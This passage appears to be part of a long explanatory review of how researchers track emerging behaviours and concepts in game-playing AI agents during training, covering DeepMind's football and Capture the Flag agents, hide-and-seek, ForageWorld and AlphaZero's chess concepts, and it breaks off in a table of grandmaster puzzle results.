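The study borrows the ideas of passing, possession and interception from human football. It also borrows a more elaborate statistic, off-ball scoring opportunity, which estimates how well a player without the ball has positioned itself. For each place on the pitch, the statistic multiplies the probability that the ball goes there, the probability that the player controls it, and the probability of scoring from there.

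This statistic rose during training, although no reward depended on it directly. The researchers refitted its settings at each checkpoint, including the players' usual speed and their chance of scoring from each distance, so it can rise when players learn to shoot better, even if they stand in the same places. Using the same settings at every checkpoint would show how much of the increase came from positioning.

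The probe task could also mis-score tactics that depend on this game's unusual rules. The ball rebounds from the edge of the pitch, and the paper notes that players could use this deliberately. If the passer bounced the ball off the left edge to a receiver on the right, the attempt would score 0. Ordinary pass counts would include this pass, but would not show how the ball reached the receiver.

The concept probes have a similar limit. The researchers defined 44 yes-or-no features, such as whether the player is closest to the ball, and trained classifiers to read them from the player's memory. For this feature, balanced accuracy was 0.88 from the memory and 0.65 from the raw observations, so the network had made the information easier to extract. For whether the teammate was on the ground, accuracy was lower from the memory (0.79) than from the raw observations (0.87), perhaps because this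 mattered less to the player's decisions. As in XLand, the researchers also mapped the internal states, but they labelled the map with the same kind of football features. They did not go on to group behaviours automatically, which DeepMind had done in Capture the Flag.

### What people saw in the matches

The researchers also describe seeing close duels for the ball, rapid changes of direction and dribbling around opponents when they watched matches. The Independent mentions through balls, chips and tackles. The published statistics don't count any of these directly, but they all have names in human football, so watching matches does not remove the bias towards familiar tactics. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, a 2025 study of four-legged robots, also describes new tactics in familiar terms. Its attackers progressed from simple shots to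 rebounds, and learned to choose between passing and running alone.

When Liu and colleagues trained players without guidance from the drills, the players in two of three experiments crossed the pitch by rolling on the floor. In the third, they learned to run but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. None of the statistics measured rolling or handling the ball.

Existing statistics could still have hinted at the rolling. The study counts a player as fallen if any part of it above the shins touches the ground, so a rolling player would spend most of its time fallen but still move across the pitch. Either statistic alone could come from a clumsy beginner, but the two together would have been a good reason to watch a match.

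## Automatically discovered behaviours in Capture the Flag

The football researchers could count passes because passing already had a name and a definition. Three years earlier, another team at DeepMind had looked for behaviours without a predefined list, using an algorithm that groups short stretches of recorded play. The team also studied the same training run with a long fixed list of questions about the game, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

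### The game and the training run

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. There are two teams of two players, and each team has a base with a flag. To score, a player must take the opponents' flag and carry it home while its own team's flag is at the base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map varies from game to game, and the agents see only the picture on the screen.

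Thirty agents trained together, for about 450,000 games each. As in the football study, weaker agents sometimes copied stronger ones. A win or loss comes only once per game, too rarely to learn from, so each agent also received internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. The sizes of these rewards also changed during training, in whatever direction helped the agents win.

The agents' Elo rating rose steadily. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's own account of the project, reports that the rating passed that of average human players after about 100,000 games and that of strong players after about 180,000.

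### Two hundred questions about the game

For the fixed list, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, giving 200 features. For each feature, they used logistic regression to fit a concept probe to the agent's memory activations in 4.5 million game situations. They repeated this at several points in training and probed an untrained network for comparison.

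Each probe score is the area under an ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a random situation where the answer is yes than to a random one where it is no. Guessing scores 50 per cent. For the feature "both flags are stray", meaning that both flags lie dropped away from their bases, the trained agent scored 91 per cent, while a baseline agent that had trained only against copies of itself scored 70 per cent. A single screen image is unlikely to show both flags on the ground, so the trained agent must have remembered more of what had happened.

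Knowledge about the agent's own base appeared first, followed by knowledge about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and the teammate's situation. The researchers point out that the early items were the most immediately useful. They may also have been the easiest to see, because players start each game in their own base and the indoor maps colour each base red or blue.

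After 45,000 games, a probe could detect whether the teammate was holding the flag, but only by combining many activations. By around 200,000 games, a single neuron (one activation in the network) indicated this. A probe that reads the whole memory could score equally well before and after such a change, so the researchers also looked for the one neuron that best separated "yes" from "no" with a simple cutoff. They called a neuron selective if this rule was right more than 97 per cent of the time over 100 games. This standard is strict for common situations but lenient for rare ones, because always predicting "no" is right 98 per cent of the time when something is true only 2 per cent of the time.

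As with any concept probe, these results don't show what the agent did with its knowledge. An agent that follows its teammate and one that deliberately goes elsewhere both need to know where the teammate is.

### Grouping two-second clips

To study behaviour, Jaderberg and colleagues adapted an idea from research on mice. Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior*, had filmed mice with a depth camera and used an algorithm to divide their movements into short, recurring units. The Capture the Flag version worked as follows:

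1. **Record games.** For each agent under study, including copies from different points in training, the researchers recorded 1,000 games in which two copies of the agent played against two scripted bots of medium skill. They pooled all the recordings.
2. **Describe each step.** The game engine supplied 56 yes-or-no features for every step. They covered how far the player was from the other players, the bases and the flags, what kind of room it was in, whom it could see, where the flags were, and who had just tagged someone or picked up a flag.
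3. **Cut the games into clips.** Each clip lasts two seconds, or 30 steps, and so consists of 30 × 56 = 1,680 yes-or-no values. A five-minute game gives 150 clips per player.
4. **Compress the clips.** One neural network reduced each clip to 128 numbers, and another tried to reconstruct the clip from them. Training the two together favours numbers that preserve the main features of the clip, so similar clips tend to get similar numbers.
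5. **Find clusters.** The researchers took 400,000 compressed clips and fitted 32 overlapping clouds of points to them, a method called a Gaussian mixture model.
6. **Count.** They calculated how often each agent's play fell into each cluster in an average game. The resulting list of 32 frequencies is the agent's behavioural fingerprint.

In step 5, the model treats the compressed clips $z$ as draws from the distribution

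$$p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{32} w_k \, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

where $w_k$ is the share of clips that belong to cloud $k$, $\mu_k$ is its centre, and $\Sigma_k$ describes its width in each direction. A clip belongs to the cluster whose term in the sum is largest.

The algorithm finds the clusters without definitions of camping or defending, and people named them afterwards. The paper names about half a dozen, including some that are hardly strategies, such as waiting to re-enter the game after being tagged.

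### The strategy that came and went

The researchers plotted three of the clusters throughout training. In *opponent base camping*, which appeared early, the agent waits in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. In *home base defence*, it guards its own base. This behaviour became common again towards the end of training, when the agents' internal penalty for an opponent's capture had also grown. In *teammate following*, the agent stays with a teammate who is carrying the flag. Following became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.

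Testing only the final agent would therefore have missed a strategy that was once a large part of its play. The Elo curve would not have shown this change either, because it rose both while following spread and while it declined. Object Counting in hide-and-seek also peaked early, but people had designed a test for that ability, whereas in Capture the Flag nobody had to decide in advance that following was worth measuring.

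Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) write that following fell out of favour as the agents learned to cooperate in a more complementary way, presumably by dividing up the work. This is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the clusters. An agent can follow a flag carrier only while there is one, so if later agents carried the flag home faster, following would take up less of each game even if they chose it just as often. Dividing the time spent following by the time the teammate held the flag would separate these explanations. Using the same bots as opponents at every checkpoint makes the counts comparable, but it may also affect how much following appears, since strong agents may not need to escort a teammate against medium bots and might still do so against better players.

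The researchers already had a probe task that could have tested their explanation. In "fetch", two agents collect flags with no opponents on the map, so they do best if they coordinate their routes. A pair of the final agents, which had never trained on fetch, scored 37 flags per match. Pairs of a simpler agent that lacked the slower of the network's two memory components scored 23. Running fetch on checkpoints from the middle of training would show whether cooperation improved as following declined, but the researchers report fetch scores only for trained agents.

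The fingerprints also made it possible to compare agents with people. For two fingerprints $p$ and $q$, the researchers used the Hellinger distance,

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{32}\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\right)^2}$$

which is 0 if the fingerprints are identical and 1 if they have no behaviour in common. For example, if one player spends 64 per cent of its time attacking and 36 per cent defending, and another does the reverse, the distance is 0.2. Human play was closest to that of the agents after 200,000 games, around the time their rating passed that of strong human players. By the end of training they were much better, and less like people.

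### What clustering still assumes

Clustering removes the need to list behaviours, but people still make several choices that limit what it can find.

An algorithm can only group clips by what the input features record. In the Capture the Flag study, the researchers asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in the trained agents on one complicated map. After six hours, the testers could win consistently, because they had studied the agents' preferred routes, drawn maps, and planned ways round them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 per cent of the time. The 56 features distinguish bases, corridors and empty rooms, but do not record which corridor an agent takes, so an algorithm using them would miss the route preferences that the testers found by playing.

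**The length of a clip.** *Q&A* (Datta, 2019), an introduction to the mouse method by one of its inventors, explains that behaviour has structure at many timescales at once. The mouse researchers concentrated on units of about a third of a second because their recordings showed a clear rhythm at that scale. The Capture the Flag paper gives no similar reason for choosing two seconds. A plan that takes a minute would be spread over 30 clips, and the fingerprint ignores their order, which could matter a great deal. Datta reports that mice that smell a fox show fear by putting their usual units of movement into new sequences, without adding new units. If an agent did the same, the counts of individual clusters might change very little. Newer methods still depend on the choice of length. *Behavior Graphs* (2026), which analyses recordings of robots, also averages over windows of time before clustering,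 though it then links the clusters into a graph that preserves some of the order.

Jaderberg and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at 32. There is no correct number, and Datta notes that even the mouse method, which chooses its own number, finds more units when it has more data. *Evaluation of unsupervised learning algorithms for the classification of behavior* applied four methods to the same mouse videos and obtained 12, 24, 25 and 40 clusters. For simulated agents, *Learning from the Test* (2026) found fewer behaviour patterns with a looser cutoff for treating two recordings as alike, but still found hundreds for a walking robot at the loosest setting.

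This is especially a problem for new strategies, because they are usually rare at first. With 400,000 clips and 32 clusters, the average cluster has 12,500 clips. A tactic that makes up 0.1% of play contributes only 400, and the algorithm may well merge them into a larger cluster. Pooling recordings from all of training helps, since a tactic that is rare at one checkpoint may be common at another, but it means the clustering has to wait until training is over. If researchers fitted the clusters halfway through training and then kept them fixed, the method would assign every later clip to one of the old clusters, even if it matched none of them well.

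Datta warns that when people label animal behaviour, they favour behaviours they already have words for. Clustering only delays this bias until people name the clusters. The names in the Capture the Flag paper are all familiar to people who play such games, and a cluster that nobody could describe in two words would be less likely to appear in a graph, even though it might be the most interesting one. The study is therefore good evidence that clustering can show when a strategy comes and goes, but much weaker evidence that it can reveal a strategy people have never seen.

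### Hide-and-seek without the labels

A later study, *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), came closer to testing this. Its method clusters recordings at two levels, by the behaviour of the whole group and by that of each agent. It needs only the agents' observations and actions, not their networks or rewards.

They first tried it on simple games, including one in which two agents earn the same reward for going to any of three combinations of places. In one training run, the agents switched back and forth between two of these combinations. The final reward could not show which one the agents had settled on, because it was the same for both, but the clusters showed each switch. The clusters also showed that only one of the two agents was changing where it went.

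The researchers then took four of OpenAI's published hide-and-seek checkpoints, one from each of the first four phases. They recorded 100 episodes of each, shuffled them, and ran the method without labels showing which checkpoint each episode came from. The clusters matched OpenAI's phases well. Ramp defence lay slightly closer to fort building than to ramp use, possibly because the seekers cannot easily reach the hiders during either ramp defence or fort building.

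This result is much better than those of OpenAI's transfer tests, two of which did not distinguish fort builders from beginners. However, the experiment left out box surfing, an unexpected strategy. Surfing might well have formed its own cluster, because the inputs included the positions of the agents and boxes, but someone would still have had to watch an episode to identify it. The four checkpoints also came from phases that people had already identified. Finding those phases in a continuous run, with many checkpoints of mixed behaviour, would be harder.

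Omidshafiei and colleagues note that storing recordings from the whole of training takes a lot of resources. They suggest saving new ones only when play departs from the clusters already found. Clustering would then flag new behaviour during training as well as describe it afterwards, but they did not build this. Clustering is also harder when the inputs come from the network itself, because its internal representations change during training. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), which tracks problem-solving strategies in language models, avoids this by computing all its features with a single frozen copy of the model from early in training.

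### Foraging agents studied like animals

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, took the connection with animal research further. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a modified version of the survival game Craftax. The agent lives on a 96 by 96 grid but sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It eats cows, which live in scattered patches and take time to return once eaten. It must also drink, sleep and avoid predators. Each episode has a new map.

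The agent earns 0.5 points per step when its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 points less for each one that falls below. Nothing rewards exploration directly. The researchers also added a second training task, in which the network predicts its position relative to where it started.

They studied the agents with several tools from research on animals:

- **Path analysis** showed that a trained agent begins each episode with loops that leave the starting point and return to it, each covering a new direction. Later it travels mostly between food patches it has already found. Ants and bees search unfamiliar ground in similar loops, although the comparison rests on how the paths look.
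- **A regression on the agent's choices** covered 7,978 decisions by five agents about which patch to revisit. The agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and tended to avoid those where they had met predators.
- **Concept probes** could read the agent's position from its memory for moments up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. The researchers take the future positions as a sign of planning. But this ability disappeared in agents without the extra position task, so it did not arise from foraging alone.
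- **Clustering** used only the length of the agent's steps and the angle of its turns, over windows of seven steps. It found three kinds of movement: short-range, often near food; medium-range, often near predators; and long-range.

In an article also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that they had not expected the exploration loops. They found them only by dividing up paths tens of thousands of steps long. The discovery depended on a general tool for describing movement and on people who examined the results and knew how insects search. Neither a reward curve nor a short probe task could have shown the loops, because they take a long time to unfold.

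The study compared checkpoints using a fixed set of behavioural statistics, including distance from the starting point, exposure to predators and how often the agent made tools. Early in training, the agents mostly stayed still near the start, which the researchers call "fishing". At around 20,000 training iterations, several statistics changed abruptly: the agents travelled further, made many more tools, and balanced food against water more carefully. The study reports the clustering only for trained agents, so it cannot show when the three kinds of movement emerged, or whether an earlier kind disappeared as teammate following had.

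The timing of the abrupt change is also approximate. A full run has about 45,800 iterations, and the researchers logged data every 2,048, which gives some 22 points on each curve. A change that took 2,000 iterations would look instantaneous. According to the list of training settings, the researchers also pruned the network at step 20,000, removing most of its weaker connections. If the plotted agents had pruned networks, and if steps and iterations are the same unit, pruning may have contributed to the shift. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that pruned and unpruned agents behaved much alike by the end, which makes this less likely, but plotting the same statistics for unpruned agents would show whether it did.

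## Chess concepts in AlphaZero during training

The ForageWorld researchers borrowed their measures from zoology because nobody had a vocabulary for how agents behave in that game. Chess players have been naming the important concepts in their game for centuries, and programmers have written exact formulas for many of them. Chess should therefore be about the best case for using a fixed list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues applied such a list to AlphaZero's network, layer by layer and checkpoint by checkpoint, and an overlapping team later searched the same system for concepts that weren't on any list.

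### Where the labels came from

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search program uses these outputs to explore possible lines of play. McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone. Its main part is a chain of 20 blocks, which the researchers count as layers, and each block adds something to the output of the block before it:

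$$z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)$$

Here $z_0$ is the input (the board, the preceding positions and details such as castling rights), and $z_d$ stands for the activations at layer $d$.

Many of the concept labels came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates positions with a hand-written formula. The formula has separate parts for material (the pieces each side has left), mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers also programmed 116 other concepts, such as whether the player to move is in check. A computer can calculate all of these for any position, so nobody had to label positions by hand.

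The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human chess. Most probes used 100,000 positions for fitting and another 30,000 for the final test. Probes for yes-or-no concepts used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Because the games were played by humans, the results describe how AlphaZero processes the kinds of position that people reach, which may differ from those in its own games.

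### Fitting and scoring the probes

To fit each probe, a weighted sum of one layer's activations, the researchers minimised

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(g(z^{(i)}) - c^{(i)}\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $c^{(i)}$ is the true value of the concept in position $i$ and $g(z^{(i)})$ is the probe's output. The first term is the average squared error. The second, called an L1 penalty, makes every weight costly, so most weights end up at exactly zero and the probe relies on relatively few of the 16,384 activations. Suppose two probes make equally large errors, but the weights of one add up to 3 and those of the other to 10. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalties are 0.03 and 0.10, so the fitting procedure prefers the first. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by checking which value worked best on positions they had not used for fitting.

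For concepts with a range of values, the score is the coefficient of determination,

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar c)^2}$$

which compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average $\bar c$. If the true values in four positions are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the probe outputs 1, 2, 4 and 5, its squared errors add up to 2. Always guessing the average, 3, gives 20. The score is therefore 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

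The researchers fitted a new probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. They compared the scores with three baselines: probes on the raw input, probes on an untrained network, and probes fitted to random labels. The input baseline matters because some concepts can be computed from the input without any chess knowledge. For example, AlphaZero's input marks the squares that each type of piece occupies, so the difference in the number of pawns is already a weighted sum of the inputs. A high score for that concept deep inside the network would not show that the network had learned anything about chess.

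### Reading the plot for material

McGrath and colleagues put all the scores for one concept into what they call a what–when–where plot. The horizontal axes are the layer and the training step, and the height of the surface is the score. The edge at layer 0 shows what a probe can extract from the input, and the edge at step 0 shows what it can extract from an untrained network. Following the surface along the training axis at a given layer shows when the concept became readable there, and following it from layer to layer at a given checkpoint shows where the network computes the concept.

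On many of the plots, the surface is low along both edges and stays low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rises steeply through the first layers and levels off by about layer 10. By that layer, the network has computed whatever the probe can read, and the later layers either pass it on unchanged or do something else.

Stockfish's material score departs from this pattern. After about 100,000 steps, it becomes *harder* to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. Someone who probed only the last layer might conclude that the network was forgetting the value of its pieces. Another measurement makes this unlikely. The researchers tried to predict the network's own value output from the concepts, using

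$$\hat v = \tanh(w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_n c_n + b)$$

where tanh is a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. In one version, the concepts were simply the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives the worth of every piece in pawns. If a pawn had a weight of 0.1 and a queen 0.9, a queen would be worth nine pawns, which is what beginners learn. After 128,000 steps, AlphaZero's piece values were close to the conventional ones.

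The network's evaluation came to match the textbook values for material around the time its later layers were diverging from Stockfish's material score. Those layers may combine material with other considerations, such as whether a piece is about to be lost, but the study does not test this.

### When the concepts appeared

The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's value from six of Stockfish's broader concepts, scaled so that their weights were comparable. Together with the probes and the opening moves, this analysis gives a rough timeline of the million-step training run.

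| Training steps | Change |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | material and space begin to help predict AlphaZero's value |
| after 8,000 | king safety, threats and mobility begin to help too, but only slightly |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | the network learns most of what it will know about material |
| about 32,000 | probe scores for many concepts start to climb; king safety, threats and mobility gain much more weight |
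| 25,000 to 60,000 | standard openings replace nearly random ones |
| 128,000 | piece values are close to the conventional ones |

Most of the change detectable with the list happens in the first eighth of training. The order also makes sense for a learner, because mobility and attack are hard to judge before knowing what the pieces are worth.

More than one training run supports this order. The concept weights are averages over three runs that started from different random network weights, and the margins of error reflect the differences between those runs. McGrath and colleagues also published a complete second set of what–when–where plots from another run. AlphaZero's preferred moves varied a good deal more between runs than the concept results did.

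### How AlphaZero's openings changed

Opening choices are a useful measure of behaviour because every game starts from the same position, and archives record what people have played from it since the fifteenth century. The researchers looked at the probabilities the network assigns to moves before any search.

For the first 25,000 training steps, the probabilities of White's possible first moves stayed roughly equal. Then the two most popular human first moves, advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn by two squares, became dominant within about 30,000 steps. The network fully adopted the king's pawn move within 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of training. The probabilities of Black's replies to it changed just as fast. Four standard replies began with a combined probability of 20 per cent, an equal share for four of the 20 possible moves, and soon reached 80 per cent.

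After both sides had advanced their king's pawns, the network also briefly favoured advancing White's queen's pawn, then switched to developing the king's knight, the move most people play. Like teammate following in Capture the Flag, this temporary preference would not show in the final agent's play.

The researchers measured variety by entropy, which for move probabilities $p_a$ is

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

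AlphaZero began training with all 20 possible first moves equally likely, which gives an entropy of $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits. By the end of training, the entropy had fallen to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In human chess, it rose from 0.33 bits in games recorded before 1800, when nearly everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

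McGrath and colleagues do not know why the two histories run in opposite directions. They suggest one possible reason, which is that the archives contain games by fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner. They also warn against reading too much into AlphaZero's final preference for the queen's pawn, because its training games were quick and included random moves to encourage exploration.

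Different runs also settled on different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, Black's main choices on the third move are to bring out a knight (the Berlin Defence) or to push the pawn on the edge of the board. Many experts now consider them equally good. Four fully trained networks gave them these probabilities:

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
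| Knight to f6 (Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Averaged over the four runs, the two moves are nearly level, at about 49 and 45 per cent, but each network developed a clear preference early and quickly. A researcher who followed only run 2 could easily have mistaken the rise of the Berlin Defence for a necessary stage in learning chess.

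### A world champion compares the checkpoints

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, examined games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. The researchers generated 100 games for each pair of checkpoints. The 32,000-step version won every game against the 16,000-step version, and the 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and 1 loss. For the 128,000-step version against the 64,000-step version, the paper reports 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which add up to 80 games, not 100.

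Kramnik thought the version trained for 16,000 steps had only a crude sense of material. In complicated positions it entered exchanges that lost pieces, and the version trained for 32,000 steps, which judged material well, took advantage. This matches the period when the value regression shows the network learning about material.

At the next two stages, he saw the main difference in king safety. The version from 32,000 steps overrated its own attacks and underrated those of its successor, which would give up pieces for a lasting attack. The version from 128,000 steps was better still at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes took the pieces its opponent sacrificed, defended against the attack, and won with the extra material. He saw less difference in quiet positions and endgames.

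The plots could not have provided this description, because a probe for king safety measures how well a weighted sum of activations recovers Stockfish's king-safety score. A network can encode that score and still misjudge an attack badly. Kramnik's comparison also has limits, since it is one expert's reading of games from a single training run and stops at 128,000 steps, when 87 per cent of training remained.

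### Information the network may not use

McGrath and colleagues discuss two standard objections to concept probes in their preprint. The first is that a probe may compute the concept itself. AlphaZero's input fully describes the position, so a sufficiently powerful probe could calculate king safety from the raw board without any help from the network, and its high score would reflect only the probe's own ability. The second is that the information a probe finds in the network may not affect anything the network does.

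Researchers usually keep probes simple so that the probe does not learn the task itself. A weighted sum cannot work out a sequence of moves, and the L1 penalty restricts it further. The network cannot add information about the position, so McGrath and colleagues interpret $r^2$ as a measure of how accessible the network makes that information to an observer who can calculate only weighted sums. The baselines support this interpretation. If the probes were learning the task themselves, they would also succeed on the input and on the untrained network. Since every point on the plot uses the same kind of probe, a rise from one checkpoint to the next has to come from the network.

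The random-label baseline scored zero everywhere, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because when every position gets its own random label, no method can predict the labels of positions it has not seen. Researchers who study language models devised a more demanding check, the control task, in which the labels are arbitrary but follow a rule that a probe could memorise. For example, each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. In chess, one could assign a random number to each square and label every position with the number of the square where White's king stands. If a probe scores 0.8 on king safety and 0.7 on this task, it is probably good at learning arbitrary rules, whereas a control score of 0.1 would be better evidence that the network has organised its activations around king safety.

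None of this shows that the network uses the information. A likely example of unused information is Stockfish's imbalance score, which rates how well particular combinations of pieces work together. The score can be read from the early layers but not from the last layer, and its weight in the value regression is small at 32,000 steps and quickly returns almost to zero. The network apparently carries the information for a while but makes little use of it in judging the position. The plot for the early layers alone would have suggested that AlphaZero had learned the concept and used it.

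The value regression partly answers the objection because it relates concepts to an output, but this relationship is still a correlation. A side with a safer king and more active pieces tends to be ahead in other ways too, and AlphaZero may be responding to those.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept more directly than with a probe by adding a multiple of the concept's vector to the activations and checking whether the network's choice of move changes as the concept would predict. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used this kind of amplification in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* to test whether AlphaZero relied on the concept vectors they had found. Adding a large multiple can put the network into a state that no real position produces, so a changed move is stronger evidence when adding a random vector of the same size doesn't change the move. Research on Hex and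 Sokoban compares probe results with agents' behaviour.

### What the list of concepts leaves out

McGrath and colleagues claim only that many human concepts can be reconstructed "at least in part", and their probes predict many of them well but not perfectly. They examined the positions where their best probe for Stockfish's total score, at layer 10 after a million training steps, was most wrong. In 12 of these positions, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

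The researchers propose that the difference comes from search. If Stockfish reaches the middle of an exchange, it keeps searching until the captures are over, so its formula doesn't need to account for them. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, and the network then has to estimate which side will come out ahead. The network would therefore have learned to account for the next move or so, which Stockfish's formula does not do. The researchers had no concept on their list for this difference, and found it because they examined the errors instead of only reporting their average size.

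The match between Stockfish's threat score and AlphaZero's activations improved during training, then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. The decline may mean that the network developed a better way to assess threats than the human formula, rather than that it forgot the concept. The probe cannot distinguish these explanations because it measures only agreement with Stockfish.

The list also largely misses whatever the second half of the network computes, since most curves level off by layer 10 of 20. One exception is the threat of checkmate on the next move, whose score keeps rising through all the layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different kind of network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such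 as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 per cent.

Chess is unusual in having many concepts already written as computer code. An online commentary, *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, calls the study a significant improvement but expresses doubt that the approach will extend to domains where nobody can write reliable formulas for the concepts.

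McGrath and colleagues also tried a discovery method, non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates a large table of activations $A$, which contains no negative numbers, as the product of two smaller tables that contain none either:

$$A \approx HF$$

Each row of $F$ is a pattern of activations, called a factor, and $H$ records how strongly each factor is present in each case. Because no entry in $F$ or $H$ is negative, factors cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognise. People then look at where a factor is strong and try to name it. The researchers could interpret several factors this way, but most of those in the later layers, where the list also had problems, remain unexplained.

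### Searching for concepts without labels

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025, journal version) looks for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge and represents it as a direction in the network's activations. It looks mainly for ideas that guide a whole sequence of moves.

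Their method replaces human labels with AlphaZero's own choices. In any position, the search program considers many lines of play and prefers one of them. If a concept $v$ is the reason for that preference, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along a rejected one:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every move } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose there are three activations and $v$ is (1, 0, 0). If the preferred line gives (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) after some move and the rejected line gives (1.2, 0.9, 1.0), the dot products are 2.0 and 1.2, so the condition holds there. For a plan that *prevents* something, the inequality is reversed.

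Many vectors fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers added more rejected lines, which branch off from the preferred one after one move, two moves and so on. They then looked for the vector with the smallest L1 norm, which the probe penalty also uses. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

To choose positions to study, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero from different points in its training. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, which means the stronger would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker. The researchers kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two networks preferred different moves. Any concept behind such a disagreement probably developed late in training. The 2023 preprint describes using the checkpoint from 512,000 steps to select puzzles. This is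 an easy way to find positions where something has changed, and it doesn't require a list of possible changes in advance.

To choose which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared the results. In the last layer of the network's main part, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' in 7,857. AlphaZero's positions also varied in more directions in one layer of the part that chooses moves, though the gap was smaller. The researchers searched these two layers because AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something there that human games did not.

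### Teachability and novelty

This procedure produces many vectors, including some that describe only a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them.

**Teachability.** For each vector, they collected other positions, called prototypes, in which it satisfied the same inequalities. The student was the latest checkpoint whose favourite move matched the final network's in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. They used this transfer test to evaluate the concept being taught rather than the student. As a control, they trained the same checkpoint on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

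The choice of student and this test together eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For the remaining concepts, a student that went through a small set of prototypes 50 times reached a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did. Part of the benefit may therefore come from prototypes being unusually instructive in general, rather than from the concept they share.

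**Novelty.** The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from a limited number of building blocks. They did this once with the main directions of variation in human games, $u_i^h$, and once with those in AlphaZero's games, $u_i^a$. The novelty score is the difference between the errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2$$

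If the human blocks leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, the score is 0.08. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every tested number of blocks $k$. This filter removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every 1,000 vectors would survive both filters.

The novelty measure is objective but indirect. It compares games using the AlphaZero network's representations of them, but a grandmaster may know an idea well and rarely get to play it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly a matter of judgement, since almost any new idea resembles a familiar one when described in words.

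### Four grandmasters

In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to solve puzzles made from the prototypes. In the first phase, they worked unaided. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without any explanation or name for the concept. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

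| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
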